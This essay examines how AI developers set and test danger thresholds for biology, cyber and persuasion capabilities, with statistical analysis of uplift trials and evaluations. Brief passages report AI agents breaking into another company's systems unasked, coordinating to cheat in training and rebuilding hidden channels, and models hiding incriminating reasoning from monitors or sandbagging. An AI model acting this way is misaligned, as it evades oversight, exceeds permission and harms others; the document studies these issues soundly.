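Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had CB-1 capability but not CB-2 capability, though it was uncertain. Part of the evidence for CB-1 was the high virology score of Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1. The score didn't show that any novice had succeeded with the model's help, but it made it hard to rule out that the model could help one, which was enough to justify the safeguards for CB-1.

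CB-2 is harder to test. The automated biology tests that Anthropic lists under CB-2 in the system card for another model, Claude Opus 5, cover designing RNA sequences and predicting which altered virus shells will still package their contents. A specialist might need these skills, but a model could have both and still be unable to take a weapon from design to use. The outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1 came closer to testing the threshold. The median grade they gave the model was well below the grade for a world-leading expert, and its long plans contained serious errors. This is reasonable evidence that the model could not yet replace such an expert, but weaker evidence that it could not help a patient team that tries hundreds of times and has the skill to discard the bad plans.

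Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026, the month before Fable 5, the first of these releases. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version concerns whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. On a plain reading, the new threshold is harder to cross, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing anybody. I don't know of evidence that the old wording would have produced a different verdict, but a developer that rewrites a threshold this close to a release should publish its verdict under both versions.

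Both Fable models launched with biology safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called the safeguards robust enough for general release but admitted they were tuned so cautiously that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. In diagnostic terms, the company wanted better specificity. Judging the change also requires knowing its effect on sensitivity, the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards still catch. Changing the safeguards was an important decision, as the release was, because the product released in June was noticeably more permissive by August.

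Anthropic restricts how its models can be used in cybersecurity, although it has no threshold that obliges it to. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that people can use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software but not to develop attacks from them. It also describes an access programme, set up with the US government, that will let scientists use the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1.

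### What happens when a model crosses

In all three frameworks, a developer can release a model that has crossed a threshold if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and also during development for models at its Critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a safety case as a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risks to manageable levels.

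Crossing a threshold can have smaller consequences than its wording suggests. At CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, which include automated filters, controlled exemptions for trusted users and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, it plans protections "at least as strong" for more kinds of use, and work to detect and respond to the new threats. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security that would stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but does not commit to meeting those recommendations alone. If Fable had been judged to have crossed CB-2, Anthropic would therefore probably have widened its biology safeguards and could probably still have released the model.

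Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company now promises less, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It still commits to delaying a model that crosses its automated research threshold if it has a clear lead over competitors and lacks a strong argument that the model is safe.

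The other two companies also take rivals into account. Google DeepMind considers whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but over many releases, every company can stay slightly above the weakest competitor while safeguards decline across the industry. Comparing each medical AI update only with the previous version has the same weakness.

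### Who decides what "many" means

Critics object that vague thresholds let developers decide for themselves when a model has crossed them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the High level for cyber "pretty vague" and points out that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. It also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need from its safeguards. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the new tracked levels but complains that the framework doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, the only real difference between the two biology levels. The framework also doesn't explain what happens when staff disagree or name who can block a release, referring only to "the appropriate governance function".

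Even the thresholds that name a human level can be read in more than one way. A model that can do the work of "any team" of AI researchers at Google might be able to replace every such team, or only the one that is easiest to automate. Models could reach the second level years before the first. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model is approaching a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold and the company judges that the critical level is still distant, the company may move the alert threshold.

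Anthropic has had to settle a similar ambiguity. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed, but AI tools keep it at the old speed. The tools have doubled the speed of progress compared with a world without them, but progress is no faster than before. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that this would not cross its research threshold, which is meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration. It also admitted that the threshold had been difficult to make measurable. Excluding this case is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the company's research before the threshold applies.

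Developers have good reasons for not using test scores to determine automatically whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic abandoned prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models as "overly rigid". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. OpenAI notes that some tests can rule out a dangerous level of ability but can't confirm one.

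Astra's results support having people check for problems in the tests and decide how much weight to give each result. The model could partly pass ExploitBench from memory, so even a perfect score would not be reliable proof of Critical ability. On a multiple-choice biology test with a mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. In another biology test, earlier versions of the model used a label that the testers had left in the software to work out how many correct answers to look for.

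This justifies using judgement about the quality of evidence, but not waiting for the results before deciding what the threshold means. Before testing Astra, OpenAI could have decided how many hardened systems count as "many", how long the model may take, and whether one success in several attempts is enough. It could still have overridden the outcome afterwards and published its reason. Developers could also state which result would have changed their verdict.

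An outside reviewer would help too, because the people who make these decisions work for companies that profit from release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with rivals. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. The trust can request a review in other cases, but a disputed CB-2 verdict doesn't require one.

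## Testing dangerous capabilities against experts and novices

A maximum-capability gate reverses the burden of proof used in medicine. To release a general-purpose model without safeguards, a developer has to show that it is too weak to be dangerous. If the gate is set at expert level, the developer has to show that the model is below that level, and a test that doesn't detect expert ability is not enough to prove it. For this reason, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

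A medical AI passes if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold, but a general-purpose model tested for dangerous capabilities passes only if the upper end is below the threshold.

### No successes in 20 attempts

Suppose experts succeed at a task in 10% of attempts, and a model fails all 20 of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which 20 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

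(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The model could therefore still be better than the experts. To rule out a success rate of 10%, the developer needs 29 attempts without a success, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Successes | Attempts | Upper limit (95%, one-sided) | Rules out 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% | No |
| 0 | 29 | 9.8% | Yes |
| 1 | 29 | 15.3% | No |
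| 1 | 46 | 9.9% | Yes |

A plan that allows no successes in 29 attempts will often reject a model weak enough that it should pass. A model with a true success rate of 2% would pass only 56% of the time. With 46 attempts and one success allowed, it would pass 77% of the time. The developer has to choose between these plans beforehand, because running 29 attempts and continuing to 46 after a success gives the model two chances to pass.

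The experts' rate is also uncertain. If the 10% came from two successes in 20 attempts, their true rate could be as low as 1.8%, and a model would have to fail about 165 times in a row for its success rate to be clearly below that.

None of this arithmetic helps if the elicitation was weak. If a model fails because it refuses, lacks a search tool or stops too early, the upper limit on its success rate applies only to that set-up. If an attacker's set-up would succeed 30% of the time, a thousand failures in the weaker one would only increase confidence in an estimate that is too low.

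Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 show how much a test's set-up can affect the results. In an RNA sequence design test, the model improved on nearly every measure when given much more time and graded reports from eight earlier attempts. On a long virology task, it scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 mark and its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic did not take the drop as a real loss of ability, because the model's answers tended to be short and often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. A rule based only on the score would have counted the model as safe on that task because its answers were brief.

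### METR's gate for models behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best ones. It is a plain case of a gate that a model passes by doing badly. The developer can skip intensive testing if the model meets three conditions:

- It scores below the best models of early 2024 on general tests.
- It scores well below both human experts and those models on cheap tests related to dangerous abilities.
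- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the pass marks blank but supplies reference scores. For two tests about laboratory protocols, they are as follows.

| | Experts | OpenAI's o1 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 33% | 20% |

The marks have to be below all of these scores, so a developer might choose 50% for ProtocolQA. If its model got 45 of 100 questions right, the upper limit would be about 53%, and the model would fail the upper-limit test. The template compares only the scores themselves, but this is not a serious problem, because a mark of 50% is so far below the experts' 79% that sampling error is very unlikely to hide an expert-level model.

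A low threshold will flag some harmless models, but a flagged model goes on to more thorough testing, so a false alarm only adds time and expense. The developer must then look for prerequisite tasks that the model cannot do, even after trying as hard to draw out its abilities as a malicious actor with a full copy of it might. That can include training the model on harmful tasks and giving it the best available tools. An outside organisation reviews the findings. If the developer still can't rule out a dangerous ability, it has to add safeguards or halt.

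For cyberattacks and AI research, the template's reference scores come only from other AI models. A developer could meet those scores without learning how its model compares with a human specialist.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known comparison with experts in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about how to deal with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks models' scores, the questions cover knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work and hard to find by searching the web. Other experts reviewed the questions. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and 172 of its 279 questions require an image.

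The experts were virologists who had not seen the questions before, and each answered questions in their own specialty. A virologist who has spent a career on one group of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. If every expert had answered every question, a model could have beaten them through breadth alone, so a threshold for replacing specialists needs to be based on comparisons within each expert's specialty.

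Experts averaged only 22.1% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Each question listed four to ten statements, and an answer counted as correct only if it selected every true statement and no others. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

This scoring makes experts look worse than they are. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently, the expert gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵). By the same calculation, a model that gets 57% of such questions right would judge about 89% of the statements correctly. The model still has a clear lead, but it is about 15 percentage points per statement, compared with 35 per question.

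| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Later in 2026 | 58% (updated version) |

Anthropic's strongest models have scored between 56% and 59% on the test since April 2026, while improving at other biological tasks. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this plateau, or the remaining questions may depend on details that no model has learned. Either way, the test is now a poor way to compare the newest models.

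### Why beating virologists did not settle the gate

A score above the experts' average counts towards the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons. It provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns replacing a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons. Such a specialist must be able to troubleshoot a published method, but must also be able to choose a promising approach and abandon a bad one, and short questions with known answers don't test that.

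A test of a prerequisite can therefore help rule out the larger ability but can't confirm it. Once a model outscores the experts, the developer needs a harder test. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a 2025 industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends combining several kinds of evidence because one evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

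For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave more weight to experts' assessments of the model's help. It would count the results as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, compared the model to a world-leading expert. None did, and only two biology experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. The experts found it excellent at bringing together published work, but said it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and built on users' mistaken assumptions without challenging them.

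Claude Mythos 5 was a harder case. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with someone skilled at using AI, and each team planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed every team with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

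Anthropic called this its strongest sign of CB-2 ability, since the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the two kinds of team were equally good. Every team used AI, so the exercise can't show that specialists would have won without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.

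Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but was close to the threshold, mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. The company also could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work. The conclusion is a fair reading of the evidence, but it depends on a few experts' impressions.

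### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI than with the other resources open to them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials but required skills also needed to build a virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

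Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the other procedures on average.

These participants had access to o3, the model that had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields. The models they used had no safety filters, so blocked answers don't explain the result. Some participants probably didn't know what to ask, or couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, for example. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells and careful handling look like.

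This result does not prove that the models were safe. The ratio of success rates with AI to those without it was 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices more than twice as likely to succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

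Ruling out a doubling takes a much larger trial. If 6.6% of novices succeed with or without AI, and the researchers want a 95% chance of showing that AI adds less than another 6.6 points, they need

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 0.066² ≈ 306

people in each group, four times as many as in this trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend 95% power for such studies because missing a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. They also want researchers to test whether any effect falls within limits chosen beforehand.

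### Novices and biologists at a desk

Studies of planning and problem-solving have found larger effects. Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, published in 2025, found enough uplift in planning to contribute to stricter safeguards for that model. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that trials before their own sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems and let them use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Overall, AI multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices with AI scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better on general molecular biology,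 scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for the novices with AI.

The comparison between novices and experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had at most 30. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the results depend heavily on who they were. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts, which could make them better than most novices at getting help from AI. The large difference between results with and without AI is stronger evidence, because the same ten people worked under both conditions on different questions.

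AI made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%. This is likely because the researchers gave participants the published paper that described the method, and finding that paper was much of the difficulty. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions to participants contained a mistake and some models refused requests.

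Anthropic has tested biologists as well as novices. To test Claude Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
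|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but it fell well short of Anthropic's threshold for notable ability, an average below 1.8 failures. The best protocol had two failures. Anthropic still treated the model as having CB-1 ability because other evidence suggested it did.

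An average is a weak basis for a maximum-capability gate, since one working protocol could be enough for an attacker. None of the 12 biologists produced one, but up to 22% of similar people might, by the same calculation as for the 20 attempts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams of three draw up plans for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. With only five teams tested, up to 45% of similar teams might produce a plan without such gaps.

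### Whether to compare with an expert or another novice

The right comparison group depends on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 cover help given to people with basic technical training, so the test should compare novices who have AI with novices who don't. The novices without AI should have the tools that the threshold names, such as those available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run.

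For a threshold like CB-2, the better comparator is an expert who works without AI and has as much time as the novice. A fourfold gain over other novices doesn't show that the model can replace an expert, because a rise from 1% to 4% may leave novices far below expert level. In the virology design problem with the published paper, novices can do fairly well while AI adds nothing. Releasing the model would then add little risk on that task, though the public paper might still be dangerous.

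Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it, and suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. The ratio is easy to understand but works poorly when the success rate without AI is high or near zero. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet group kept cells alive, so even perfect performance with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.8. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person in 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, although a single success could easily be luck. A gate should also set a limit on the success rate with AI, and both limits should apply to the upper end of the interval.

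They also recommend testing the AI by itself. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. The Oxford trial of medical advice similarly found that people using AI did worse than the AI alone. A novice who learned to interfere less with the model's answers might do much better, so a trial with inexperienced users can underestimate the danger.

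### What these designs miss

Written tests don't measure tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people pick up by doing a procedure and find hard to write down. Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap, because the procedure it tested is difficult for experts to carry out. The laboratory trial did measure some of this skill. Most novices managed to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard for them without a teacher. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about which steps would stop an attacker.

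Paid volunteers also differ from attackers. The laboratory participants received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and they could not study the tasks outside their sessions. An attacker might work for years, recruit help and keep trying after many failures. But the researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment without attracting attention and make all the steps work together.

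Trial results quickly go out of date as new models are released. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by June Anthropic had released Mythos 5. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests, using past trials to establish how scores relate to uplift. This could help decide which models need a trial. But there are still few trials to base the estimates on, and the laboratory study shows that high scores don't always lead to practical help.

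A trial that found substantial uplift remains a reason for caution about later models, which are usually at least as capable, but a trial that found none applies only to models that are no stronger than the one tested and are used no more skilfully. METR's template therefore requires a new evaluation whenever effective training compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months, because better tools and prompts can make even an unchanged model more capable.

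## Gating hazards that have no human reference level

A developer can compare a model's score on a virology test with virologists' scores. Some hazards have no such comparison group, so the threshold for a deployment gate has to come from another source.

### Why a human level can be missing

Some hazards have no human reference level because no person does anything equivalent. For example, a model that copied itself to other computers without permission and kept itself running there would be hard to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models, tests some of the abilities this would take. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In December 2025, AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions,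 partly because they struggled to obtain new computing resources and keep access to them. That judgement is now a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

In other cases people could do the task, but testing them would be illegal or unethical. Researchers can't ask volunteers to cut off a city's power or to talk strangers into harming themselves. A harmless substitute task sometimes works, as it did in the laboratory trial with novices. But CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a US think tank, warns that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

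A hazard can also have a human reference level that measures the wrong thing, because the danger comes from volume and speed. An AI's scam messages may be no more convincing than a skilled fraudster's, but the fraudster can't write a million individually tailored messages in a day.

Human ability is also a poor guide to what a model tends to do. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to attack the company. According to a timeline CSIS cites, OpenAI had accidentally given agents in training impossible tasks weeks earlier, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI patched the flaws and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt their communication channel. An employer could measure how often its staff break into other companies, but a model that matched that rate could still do great damage because it performs millions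 of tasks and all its copies share the same tendencies.

When a model already outperforms every expert, comparing it with humans can't show whether it is slightly or extremely dangerous. Models have passed experts in fewer abilities than test scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general capability. A human baseline may therefore still be useful for a whole job even when it is useless for a narrow ability.

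### Ten thousand agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years of 2,000 hours each.

This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much work people would have needed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent-hour can contain more work than a human hour. It can also contain much less, if thousands of agents pursue the same dead end. The total also doesn't show whether the work can be split up. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could finish them in an hour.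 Debugging a complex system is a longer task in METR's sense, because each fix reveals the next problem. Nobody had solved the Navier–Stokes problem before, so there is no human completion time to compare with.

For a gate, it matters more that large numbers can make an unreliable ability reliable. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking into a system. A test of 20 attempts would almost certainly (99.6%) record no successes. But if 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets in is

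1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

Ruling out a success rate that low would take about 15,000 attempts without a success. The danger is greatest where success is easy to recognise, as with a break-in or a proof that a computer can check. By contrast, someone with 10,000 untested weapon designs would still have to find out which worked.

Speed also affects how a developer monitors a model after release. A weekly review of how people use the model could come too late, since 88 hours is less than four days.

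### Building a baseline for persuasion

Researchers can sometimes build a missing baseline. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did so for persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

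The researchers tried to get the best out of the human persuaders. All were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the 56 returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

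| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over random workers was twice its lead over coached debaters, but it outperformed every group. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average. This is strong evidence about text chats between strangers. Experienced salespeople, politicians, or someone the listener already trusts might do better.

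In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is well established (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

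The comparison with debaters also helped to explain the danger. The AI sent about 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). A developer could therefore bring a chatbot down to roughly the level of a champion debater by limiting how much it writes and how fast. These limits would apply within each conversation, so the chatbot could still hold a million conversations at once.

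A gate based on these results would have to specify when to measure the effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The lasting effect is more relevant to harm, but a developer that waits ten months to measure it may already have replaced the model.

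### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer can require a new model to do no worse than one that people already use. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference for many of its safety tests of Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This kind of comparison needs no human baseline, and the developer can repeat it for each release.

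Halving an unacceptable rate of misbehaviour may still leave it too high. If people also gave Astra five times as many tasks, total misbehaviour would be 2.5 times as high. A gate should therefore limit the expected total as well as the rate.

The number of flags also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags for Astra would mean only a third less misbehaviour. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or deliberately underperform, so good results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

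The choice of test can also exaggerate progress. For one comparison, OpenAI instructed its attacker models to write jailbreak prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. Sol was bound to do badly on these prompts, so part of Astra's large lead comes from how OpenAI made the test.

For dangerous abilities, matching a model that is already public is reassuring only if someone would have noticed harm from the older model. The developer should also keep an early model as a fixed second reference to prevent the drift that can occur with medical updates.

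### The UK's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. A gate can set a limit on the share of attempts that succeed or the number of steps a model completes. The Last Ones is a 32-step range built by AISI. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. A gate that limited success on The Last Ones to half of all attempts would have passed the first version and failed the later one, although both had the same name.

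Both ranges are small networks without defences. AISI then spent five months on a much harder one, Zero Energy, a simulated research company with strong protections and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that a model solved the range the first time AISI used it.

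The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

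Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The models received only the goal of recovering the password data of an administrator account in the research part of the network. To reach it, they did original security research and built their own tools.

Several conditions made the task easier. A setup error gave the models access to protected internal services from the start, although they had no passwords. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, some Windows protections were off, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Other conditions, such as the lack of internet access, probably held the models back. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but not proof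 that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Once models always solve a fixed task, it can't set an upper limit or rank them by success rate, but they can still be compared by cost. The median successful attack on Zero Energy became 61% cheaper from one model to the next, and a gate could set a minimum cost per success based on what attackers can afford. AISI will also need harder ranges. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies invest too little in good tests because most of the benefit goes to others, which is a reason for governments to pay for them.

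Difficulty labels can also mislead. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. The labels poorly predicted how often these models would succeed, so a developer couldn't have assumed that a model that failed most easy challenges would pose no risk on hard ones.

### Task length in human hours

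Task length uses human working time as a unit of difficulty. METR gives skilled professionals and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the people take. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. A curve of this kind has the form

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t hours, h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A gate could require a model to stay below a certain length on cyber tasks, even if nobody had ever carried out the attack that the gate is meant to prevent.

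The right success rate depends on the purpose. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes, 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 10% of the time on 108-hour tasks. An employer who needs dependable work cares about the shorter tasks, but an attacker who can keep trying cares about the 108-hour ones. A maximum-capability gate should therefore use a low success rate, although METR publishes task lengths for success rates of 50% and 80%.

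The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. In its January 2026 task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a limit of 24 hours, it would have been unclear whether that model passed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that the best models could already do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks reliably, which left too few failures to set an upper bound on their abilities.

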